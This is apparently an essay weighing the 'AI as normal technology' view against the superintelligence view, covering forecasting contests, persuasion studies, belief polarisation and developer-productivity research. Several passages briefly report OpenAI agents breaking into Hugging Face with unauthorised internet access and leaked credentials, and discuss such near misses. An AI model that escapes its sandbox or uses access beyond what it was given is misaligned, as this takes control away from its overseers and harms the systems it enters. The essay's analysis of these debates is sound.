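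*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence", which would far exceed human performance but remain "in service of people". Microsoft's definition therefore assumes that people will stay in control. The same work describes campaigners who called for a pause in large AI training runs in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. Officials can measure the computing power used in a training run, but to enforce a ban on superintelligence they would first have to choose a definition of it.

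Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea incoherent partly because intelligence has no single scale. Without one, a comparison between an AI system and a person can depend on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose the AI scores 95 at mathematics and 40 at managing projects, while the person scores 60 and 70. If both skills count equally, the AI has the higher average, 67.5 to 65. If project management counts double, the person leads by about 67 to 58.

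If the AI scored higher at both, however, it would win under any weights. Alexander relies on such cases in the AI Futures Project's reply. He accepts that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but says Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. This is enough to make superintelligence a coherent idea, though it doesn't show whether anyone can build it. Today's systems excel at some tasks and fail badly at others, so their ranking still depends on the weights.

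Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, which they distinguish from capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. They criticise Amodei for mixing the two in his description of "powerful AI". He includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and directing experiments, which people have to let AI do. The distinction is useful because AI can now solve important open problems in mathematics, but that ability does not by itself give it control of a laboratory.

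But the distinction between capability and power itself assumes that AI will have only the power people give it. Narayanan and Kapoor imply this when they write that power depends on how people design the environment in which AI operates. Alexander fears that a sufficiently capable system would take power that nobody gave it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they used internet access that nobody had authorised, so capability already brings some power with it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had designed an insecure environment.

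Word choice affects how people judge that incident too. Sinha objects to reports of "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency", which make the software sound as if it planned an escape. Sinha instead describes agents bypassing barriers and using leaked credentials, which sounds more like a security failure. Neither description shows how a more capable system would behave.

### "Normal" and "artificial intelligence"

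Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They added "normal" to oppose the habit of treating AI as an exception. Many readers have understood the word differently. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* associates it with smartphones, apps and autocorrect, whereas Narayanan seems to have in mind gradual progress towards AI that could run a whole company. *AI is not normal technology* reads the word as a judgement of AI's importance, and objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

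A writer in Prospect who is "deeply sympathetic" to the argument still worries about the word. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell is more positive, and counts "constructive misinterpretation" among the features that could make the phrase catch on.

Chalmers's test also helps with the words "normal" and "abnormal". Alexander calls AI abnormal because millions of people can use it without waiting for their institutions, which makes it perhaps the fastest-spreading technology ever. Narayanan and Kapoor call it normal because they think people can manage it like earlier technologies. Both descriptions could be true. Without those words, the two sides still disagree about whether the old ways of managing technology will keep working as AI improves.

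The linguist Emily M. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence", which both camps use, has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would cover the varied topics of a 1956 summer project and appeal to a funder. People now use it for systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate texts and match faces. Bender thinks that grouping these systems makes them look like one thing that learns flexibly, when they are separate systems with separate purposes.

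*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) adds that popular usage of "AI" doesn't distinguish existing tools from speculative systems that may never exist. If these critics are right, "AI will transform the world within years" and "AI is normal technology" both lack a clear subject. Narayanan and Kapoor are especially open to this criticism because they apply their thesis to every technology the term covers.

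Bender's argument is stronger against the umbrella term than against today's general-purpose models. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a model such as ChatGPT or Claude plus a program that guides its research. People use the same models to write code and give advice, so a single system does perform very different jobs. A word can also be useful without a strict definition. Sinha, who shares much of Bender's criticism, applies Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which members of a group resemble one another in overlapping ways but share no single feature. Still, Bender is right that people who discuss AI without a working definition risk incoherence.

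### Who counts as human?

Narayanan and Kapoor think one exchange with Alexander best illustrates how hard it is to argue across worldviews. It began with their prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that such tasks involve a lot of irreducible error, which no forecaster can remove because the events are partly random, and that trained people are already close to the limit this sets on accuracy.

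Alexander agreed that a limit exists, but he argued from the history of forecasting, as well as from evolution, that people may be far from it. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. By 2010 the observer would have named individual superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and by 2020 teams of them. Alexander compared mistaking the best forecasters so far for the best possible ones to learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that light must travel at the same speed.

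Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander that they had meant people with their tools, including AI, and not human biology. They also didn't consider the irreducible error fixed, since better polling makes better forecasts possible. They meant that a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as accurately as possible, unlike in chess, where enormous amounts of computation give AI a decisive advantage.

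Both sides can therefore cite the same history. Alexander takes it to show that the best humans of 1980 were far from the limit, while Narayanan and Kapoor take it to show that human ability grows. If they drop the phrase "human ability", they can ask how well an AI system forecasts compared with a particular group of people using particular tools.

Metaculus makes a comparison close to the original wording. Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The 0.26-point lead is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

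In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what this means. The company, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and teams consistently do better than individuals. Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price they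 were given.

Some bots now outrank nearly all the people in an open forecasting contest. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

| Who counts as "human" | Latest comparison | Has the forecasting prediction failed? |
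|---|---|---|
| Individuals in an open contest | A bot led the Metaculus Cup in August 2026 | Yes, if that lead reflects skill |
| Superforecasters working largely alone in 2024 | About equal to the best AI on ForecastBench | Not yet |
| A team of professional forecasters | Ahead of the best bots by 0.26 points | Not yet |
| A team that uses the best AI system | The team can always copy the AI's forecast | It can hardly fail |

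Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction specified trained humans, particularly teams, so it still stands, but barely. It also covered geopolitical events, while these contests include questions on other subjects. The result may also depend on the type of question. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but experts he spoke to thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts.

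Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is nearly empty if "human" includes people who use the best AI, because the AI could then outperform a human team only if the team made the AI's forecast worse. Their original phrase, "simple automated tools", avoids this problem, but they later say that human ability includes the mastery of AI, which brings the problem back. They could keep the prediction testable by limiting the human team to tools available in April 2025.

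Another useful question is whether people can still improve an AI forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, which makes sense only if superforecasters can improve the AI's forecasts. If people can no longer do that, it will still be true that human ability includes tools, but nobody will need human forecasters.

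The persuasion half of the prediction depends more on the word "self-interest" than on "human". In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat the most persuasive humans even when they had large cash incentives and time to prepare. Randomly chosen British laypeople shifted attitudes by 4.7 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 8.2 points more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also cites research in which AI was more persuasive than political consultants. If Narayanan and Kapoor had made their prediction about changing attitudes instead, it would have failed.

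They predicted something narrower, though, since a person who changes their mind about a policy after reading relevant facts has not acted against their own interest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites large experiments in which supplying many facts was a main reason AI persuaded people. AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded in 60% of first trials when arguing for a false answer and 82% when arguing for a true one. By the final trials, the figure for false answers had risen to 78%.

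Changing what people do with their money seems harder. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed their decisions. The human advisers were not trained persuaders, and giving to charity may not be against the giver's interest.

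A game in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) had a more suitable design. People or OpenAI's o3 model tried to persuade a human target to choose their preferred policy. The target earned a dollar for choosing the policy that was best for him or her, so anyone who followed bad advice missed out on the dollar. But the experimenters had assigned the targets their preferences, and the human persuaders were ordinary online recruits. A fair test of the prediction would need trained persuaders and targets with something of their own at stake.

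### Can the camps understand each other?

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. Thomas Kuhn made a similar argument about science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called rival scientific outlooks incommensurable, or lacking a common measure, because their supporters use the same words in different senses and judge theories by different standards. For followers of Ptolemy, a planet was a body that wandered among the fixed stars, so the sun was a planet and the earth was not. Copernicus's followers changed the meaning of "planet" as well as the astronomy when they called the earth one.

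Donald Davidson objected in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that anyone who explains how two outlooks differ must use a single language, as Kuhn himself did when he explained the old astronomy in modern English. Davidson also argued that we can interpret other people's words only if we assume that they are right about most things, so people must share many beliefs before they can disagree about anything in particular. If we could not translate anything a person said, we would have no reason to think that person held a rival view.

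The exchange about forecasting mostly supports Davidson. Narayanan and Kapoor could name the premise they thought Alexander had missed, and he had already accepted part of it when he wrote that human performance improves with tools. Both sides know what an election is and how to score a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor joined eight to ten moderated conversations in a year, and they report that these made it much easier to understand each other.

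Kuhn later limited his claim to small groups of terms that people have to learn together, much as they learn a second language. This milder version fits the AI dispute better. People who count tools as part of human ability tend to see better AI as adding to people's power, while those who compare AI with unaided people tend to see it as a competitor. A reader can learn both ways of speaking and still not know what to expect next from bots that almost closed a 20-point gap in little more than a year.

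## How the same evidence can drive reasonable people apart

People who understand each other's vocabulary can still disagree about the facts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that the camps disagree even about things they can already observe, such as how fast AI is spreading, and that each side seems to grow more certain of its reading as evidence accumulates. Two people can follow the rules of probability exactly and still move further apart after seeing the same facts, if they have different background beliefs about how those facts bear on the hypothesis. The growing disagreement is therefore not necessarily a sign of bias.

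### Why a failed prediction leaves room for argument

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody can test a hypothesis in physics on its own. To derive a prediction from it, a physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work, that nothing else disturbs the experiment and that various other theories are true. If the predicted observation fails to appear, the physicist can deduce only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to beliefs in general in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He held that a person can keep holding any statement true, whatever happens, by changing enough other beliefs. Philosophers call the combined idea the Duhem–Quine thesis.

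Astronomers ran into the problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied, Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where a missing one should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune very close to that spot. When Mercury also strayed, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. The two failures looked much alike, and nobody could tell from the orbits alone which belief to give up.

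Forecasts about AI depend on auxiliary assumptions too, and one of the most important is that benchmarks measure real work. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay written when OpenAI's o3 model was new, gives reason to doubt this by pointing out that evaluators test AI on neatly packaged tasks with objective answers because those are the easiest to evaluate. If AI achieved near-perfect scores but no economic boom followed, someone who had expected one could conclude either that the forecast was wrong or that the tests didn't measure real work.

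### Two people who start level and end 40 points apart

Let H be the hypothesis that AI will transform the economy rapidly, and V the assumption that benchmarks reflect real work. Let E be the observation that AI systems reach top benchmark scores while output statistics barely move. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| H: rapid transformation? | V: benchmarks reflect real work? | Probability of E | Reason |
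|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 | AI masters the work first and the economy follows after a delay, so for a while only the scores move |
| Yes | No | 0.2 | The transformation comes from abilities the tests miss, so top scores shortly before it would be mostly a coincidence |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | If AI could really do the work, top scores would normally come with at least some rise in output |
| No | No | 0.6 | Developers train their systems to pass the tests, and workplaces hardly notice |

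Ruth and Omar both accept this table, and both give H a probability of 50%. They differ only about V, which Ruth considers 90% likely and Omar 10%. Ruth calculates:

P(E | H) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

P(E | not H) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24

Ruth's likelihood ratio is 0.56 divided by 0.24, or about 2.3, so seeing E raises her probability for H to 70%. Omar's two figures are reversed, so the same evidence lowers his to 30%. Ruth interprets E as a lag before a boom, while Omar thinks it shows companies training their models to do well on tests.

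More evidence of the same kind widens the gap. If E happens again in an independent test, Ruth goes to 82% and Omar to 18%. With enough repetitions they approach 90% and 10%, their original opinions of V. Those opinions never change, because E is equally probable (0.4) whether or not benchmarks reflect real work. Ruth and Omar could collect test scores and economic statistics for years and become steadily more certain without learning anything about V, the source of their disagreement.

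To make progress, they need evidence about V. Once they have seen E, each gives H a probability of 0.25 + 0.5v, where v is that person's probability for V. Suppose evaluators give top-scoring AI systems the corresponding jobs in ordinary workplaces, and the systems fail in a way that is nine times as probable if benchmarks don't reflect real work as if they do. Ruth's confidence in V falls from 90% to 50%, so her probability for H falls back to 50%. A more convincing failure would make her count E against rapid transformation. An equally convincing success would bring Omar's probability for H back up to 50%, and a more convincing one would make him count E in favour of rapid transformation. A single shared result can't make them swap places, since it moves both in the same direction. If it settled V, however, they would agree on H, at 75% if the benchmarks reflect real work and at 25% if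 they don't.

Researchers including Narayanan and Kapoor have proposed a similar test, "open-world evaluations", in which AI systems carry out long, realistic tasks that don't fit into a benchmark. In May 2026, Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter described this as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. But the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the prompt nor the code, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing software. Learning about V from such a demonstration requires more auxiliary assumptions.

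Narayanan and Kapoor would probably also reject the 0.2 in the table's third row. They think adoption would be slow even if AI could do the work, so they would expect E whether or not benchmarks reflect real work. If we raise that probability to 0.6, Ruth ends at 48% and Omar at 29%, and neither takes E as support for rapid transformation. The camps disagree about at least two auxiliary assumptions: how good the tests are and how fast capable systems change the economy, so evidence about the tests alone would not settle the dispute.

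### When it is rational to diverge

Polarisation can be rational, though psychologists long treated it as a clear sign of irrationality. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when it is. They considered two people who agree about which factors influence which, and about the probabilities that connect them, but differ in their prior beliefs. If those prior beliefs can affect the probability of the data only through the hypothesis, both people must have the same likelihood ratio and move in the same direction, so divergence is an error. If a background belief affects that probability by another route, as V does for Ruth and Omar, one person's ratio can be above 1 and the other's below it.

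Jern and colleagues examined the eight simplest patterns of dependence. They proved that divergence is impossible in five and showed by example that it can happen in the other three. They also ran six simulations of those three patterns, each with 20,000 random sets of probabilities. Depending on the simulation, between 4.8% and 11.7% of the sets produced divergence, so it doesn't require very carefully chosen numbers.

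They then tested whether people reason this way. They told 417 online participants how common four diseases were, showed them two conflicting test results for a patient, and asked which of two classes the patient's disease was more likely to belong to. When one result indicated a common disease and the other a rare one, the rational response was to dismiss the result for the rare disease as a probable error and become more confident in the original diagnosis. Among participants who first had to choose the more believable test, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group for whom the results should have cancelled out. Participants who did not have to choose most often became less certain. Prior beliefs moved people in the right direction, but many still got the answer wrong.

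These findings don't justify every divergence. The philosopher Kevin Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that a standard Bayesian can't expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Before Ruth sees any results, she is 50% confident and gives E a probability of 40%. Since E would raise her confidence to 70%, its absence must lower it to about 37% on average, so that her expected confidence stays at 50%. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who breaks this rule by becoming surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that even predictable polarisation can be rational, but he gives up standard Bayesian assumptions to reach that conclusion.

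A forecaster who keeps to those assumptions can test for this problem before new evidence arrives. Someone who says slow economic growth would support the normal technology view should be able to name a growth rate that would weaken it. Someone who takes rapid improvement in AI as support for the superintelligence view should be ready to lose confidence in it if improvement is slow.

### How worldviews survive bad news

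The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their theories and tried to distinguish good protection from bad. In a 1970 essay, he described science as a competition between research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims its supporters refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions they adjust when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of those come true, as with Neptune, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures after the event.

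Narayanan and Kapoor's hard core is their causal account of how AI affects society. Their predictions about elections or persuasion belong to the protective belt, so they could keep the account even if one of those predictions failed. In the other camp, Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim in the superintelligence view combines a direction with a speed. If events came more slowly than expected, a supporter could therefore give up the claim about speed and keep the one about direction.

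Supporters of the superintelligence view can retreat only so far, however. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a transformation eventually, so much of the disagreement would disappear if the supporters allowed 50 years for it. The supporters can freely revise the particular year they predict, but "within years" has to stay in the hard core of their view.

By Lakatos's standard, both programmes have had some success. "AI 2027" predicted that AI would be speeding up a leading company's research during 2026, and METR's estimate for Anthropic fits that prediction. The modest gains at software companies where AI writes nearly all the code fit Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about programming benchmarks. Narayanan recalled that many people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote that much code. So far, each programme has predicted best in the setting it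 emphasises, which is the laboratory for "AI 2027" and the workplace for Narayanan and Kapoor.

Lakatos set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. He allowed that it might recover, so a scientist could reasonably stay with it while admitting its poor record. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, the standard can never give anyone grounds to give up. This is a serious weakness in a dispute about how soon something will happen, because governments have to act without waiting decades to see which programme does better.

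### Excuses that are sometimes true

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts and went back to them once the outcomes were clear, to study how they reacted when they were wrong. Some said that only their timing was off. Others said that the event they predicted had almost happened. For example, people who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to keep power pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said that the conditions of the forecast had never been met, that an outside shock had upset everything, that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to be judged on their forecasts, or that they had made the right mistake, because the opposite error would have been worse.

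Any of these defences can be correct, since coups do sometimes nearly succeed. Tetlock's evidence of bias was that experts used them selectively. Experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had almost been right, but those whose forecasts had come true seldom said they had almost been wrong. Experts whose forecasts failed also changed their minds much less than Bayes' rule required.

The timing defence is the obvious one for Kokotajlo's team, which can move its dates and has done so, most recently to earlier ones. Moving a date is often the right response to evidence, but it should come with a change in confidence. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid transformation a 50% chance of happening within ten years and thinks that, if it does, it is equally likely to arrive in each of those years. The average arrival date is then 5.5 years away. If five years pass without it, the average moves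 to year 8, but the probability that it will arrive within the ten years falls from 50% to 33%. A forecaster who reports only the new date leaves out this drop in probability. Similarly, if METR's estimate justified earlier dates, a later finding that research at Anthropic had slowed down again should push them back.

The normal technology camp can also put off conceding, but in a different way. Narayanan insists on distinguishing between delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, achieving recursive self-improvement and causing an intelligence explosion. He is right about each distinction, and people often confuse these stages. But the distinctions also let a sceptic respond to each new stage by pointing to the gap before the next one. If every stage has an 80% chance of leading to the next, an explosion has a 33% chance once companies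 delegate tasks. That should rise to 41% when they automate the tasks, 51% when they automate whole processes and 64% when progress speeds up. A sceptic who keeps pointing to the next gap and never raises the probability is no longer revising their beliefs.

Both camps can use Tetlock's defence about unmet conditions, because both attach conditions to their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to handle the misuse of AI if governments invest in resilience, but they reported in their newsletter in May 2026 that governments had been reluctant to do so. If a disastrous AI-assisted attack happened tomorrow, they could truthfully say that nobody had tried their policy. They could keep the claim testable by saying now how much investment would count as trying the policy.

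Arguing from near misses suits people who fear a loss of control. They can describe the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a near miss, and perhaps it was. But anyone who counts near misses as evidence of danger should also count the occasions when a system could have escaped but didn't, or when ordinary security stopped it.

### The reception of GPT-5

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In the guide, they called this strange. Their thesis does not depend on slow technical progress, so they think a disappointing model should change a reader's mind about it no more than a breakthrough should. They also questioned how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product update had changed their view of AI's whole trajectory.

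This passes the roulette test better than most commentary on AI does, since people who count every event in their own favour would have welcomed the new readers without comment. But Narayanan and Kapoor did not treat the release as completely neutral. They called GPT-5 a success because it chose automatically between faster models and slower "thinking" ones, which greatly increased use of the thinking models. Fewer than 1% of users had been using those on any given day. They found the release "highly consistent" with AI companies accepting that they must build useful products and help people adopt them, instead of counting on superintelligence to remove the obstacles. That reading gives their account some support, but it is fair only if the opposite behaviour would have counted against them, such as companies neglecting their customers and keeping their best systems for automating research.

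Their rule about breakthroughs also works better for the economy than for safety. As they wrote in May 2026, an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A new model that finds security flaws much faster than defenders can repair them would therefore be evidence about the safety half of their thesis as soon as it appeared.

### What would count against each view

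Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They have also named earlier signs. In a discussion with Cotra about AI's speed limits, Narayanan said it would count strongly against his position if AI could transfer what it learned in games to open-ended tasks, or if developers could build truly convincing simulations of the world. In the guide, he and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for comparing AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They expect such moments to test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. For example, if agents reached that level in law, slow change at law firms would be strong evidence for the normal technology view, and reorganisation within a year would be strong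 evidence against it.

Recursive self-improvement, the exception that Narayanan already allows, is a less useful sign. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote of it, "We are not there yet". By that definition, AI could make research many times faster without triggering the exception, as long as a few people still took part. In his September note, Narayanan also argues that researchers' productivity is visible at once but that true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. He may well be right, but anyone who uses this argument to discount reports of faster research should say in advance what result they would accept as progress. Otherwise, no report could count against their view until years later.

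Kokotajlo's team has made its forecasts easier to check in some ways, by publishing dated milestones and grading its own scenario. But in 2025 its members gave strong AGI only better-than-even odds of arriving within ten years, so a decade without it would be weaker evidence against their view than its arrival would be against the rival view. Suppose one side gives strong AGI a 60% chance of arriving within the decade, the other gives it 5%, and a reader starts at even odds between them. If it arrives, the reader should become 92% confident in the first side. If it doesn't, the reader should still give that side 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor have taken the greater risk on this question, and the superintelligence camp could match it only by giving probabilities much closer to certainty.

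## Three bodies of evidence that the camps read differently

Researchers have already collected a good deal of evidence on how people use AI, what programmers produce with it and how much it speeds up AI research. The two camps draw different conclusions from most of it.

### How fast people are adopting AI

A widely shared chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Netflix, Spotify, Facebook, Twitter or Instagram did. People who expect rapid change take this as a sign that AI avoids the delays that slowed earlier technologies.

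Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the chart compares unlike things. Social networks are of little use until friends have joined, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a limited catalogue. The chart also stops after two months. Over the following year ChatGPT apparently grew from 100 million users to 200 million, so its average monthly gain fell from 50 million to about 8 million. The social network Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT at first but then disappointed.

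Their broader objection is that "deployment is not diffusion". A company deploys a capability by making it available, which for a chatbot can happen almost instantly. Measuring diffusion also requires knowing how many people use the capability, for how long and for what. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI adoption feels faster than earlier waves did, and they have stopped dismissing this feeling as a bias. Families who bought a computer in the 1990s had usually waited years for the price to fall and had practised at work or at a friend's house. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to.

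Just before GPT-5, almost a year after "thinking" models were released, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them daily. This is a good reason not to count everyone with a ChatGPT account as a user of the best AI. It is weaker evidence that habits change slowly. Use jumped once GPT-5 chose the model automatically, so most users had needed a better product rather than years of practice.

The figure is also old. By 2026, programmers at least were using AI intensively. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using it daily. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Some of these researchers use up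 to $23,000 worth of agent time in a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). However, these people are unusually keen, and we can learn little from their habits about AI use in hospitals or law firms.

Even among programmers, adoption looks much faster when measured by spending than by output. He et al. studied a software company where average monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856. Over the same months, each developer's average number of pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging) rose about 1.7-fold. The gains in output were very uneven. The quarter of developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Heavy use may partly be a result of high productivity,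 so these differences don't prove that light users would triple their output by using AI more.

The camps make different auxiliary assumptions here about which barrier takes longest to overcome. Instant deployment removes most of the delay if earlier technologies were held back mainly by lack of access, but very little if they were held back mainly by the need to redesign work.

The company in He and colleagues' study offers some evidence for each assumption. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year, and within a few months automated code reviews outnumbered human ones. This was much faster than factories' reorganisation around electricity, which took decades. But adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.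 The company also had unlimited AI budgets and eager management, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry.

A better test would follow a representative sample of workplaces outside software. Researchers would record which tasks people do with AI, for how many hours, and whether the employer has changed its staffing, procedures or rules as a result. If access is what matters, such changes should follow within a year or two of heavy use. If hours of use keep climbing for five years while procedures stay the same, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the slow barrier.

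### Whether test scores and extra code become useful output

In the Asterisk statement, both teams accept that AI can score high on a benchmark and still fail at everyday work. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They disagree about the size of the gap between benchmark scores and everyday performance, and so about construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kokotajlo's team trusts some tests, such as RE-Bench and HCAST, more than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

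In SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, an AI system has to fix a problem in existing software, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's research, the people who maintain such software rejected half of the repairs that passed the tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If that proportion held generally, a system that scored 90% would produce acceptable repairs about 45% of the time.

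A forecaster who expects exponential progress can treat a twofold gap as a short delay. One who thinks the rejected half failed for lack of judgement, and who thinks judgement improves slowly, would expect the gap to last.

The main results of He and colleagues concern output at work. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, because early adopters were already far more productive and comparing them with non-users would have been misleading. To estimate what would have happened anyway, they used coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months.

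Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The company had reached its target in ten months. But part of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and He and colleagues can't tell how much of that part came from AI. Their main estimate is that a developer's own use of AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with continued use. Two other statistical methods gave smaller gains from adoption, roughly 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain could be due to chance.

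The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that colleagues later had to undo stayed flat. The drawback was weaker code review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Shallow review can let through problems that take years to show, so the flat rate of reversals is only mildly reassuring.

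Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of software development using public GitHub data and Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI. Their estimates cover three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

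| What they counted | Level after adopting all three generations (1 = no AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, and releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, is only 0.25. For one stage in which the two start with equal weight, multiplying the AI-assisted input by g while human effort stays the same multiplies the output by:

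(½ × g^(−3) + ½)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Doubling the code would raise that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a 17-fold increase in code can yield almost no increase in output after a few stages.

Counting releases also has limits. If AI lets developers put more into each release, a 30% increase in releases understates the benefit. Demirer and colleagues checked this partly by studying four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but people's total use of apps in the first three months after launch did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The marketplace data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could be where much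 of the benefit is.

For Narayanan and Kapoor, these results are close to what they predicted. AI made one step much faster, and other steps then held up the process. Someone who holds the superintelligence view can accept every number and reply that the steps still done by people are the next ones AI will take over. The company that He and colleagues studied had already moved much of its code review to machines. On this reading, the 30% figure should rise with each generation of tools.

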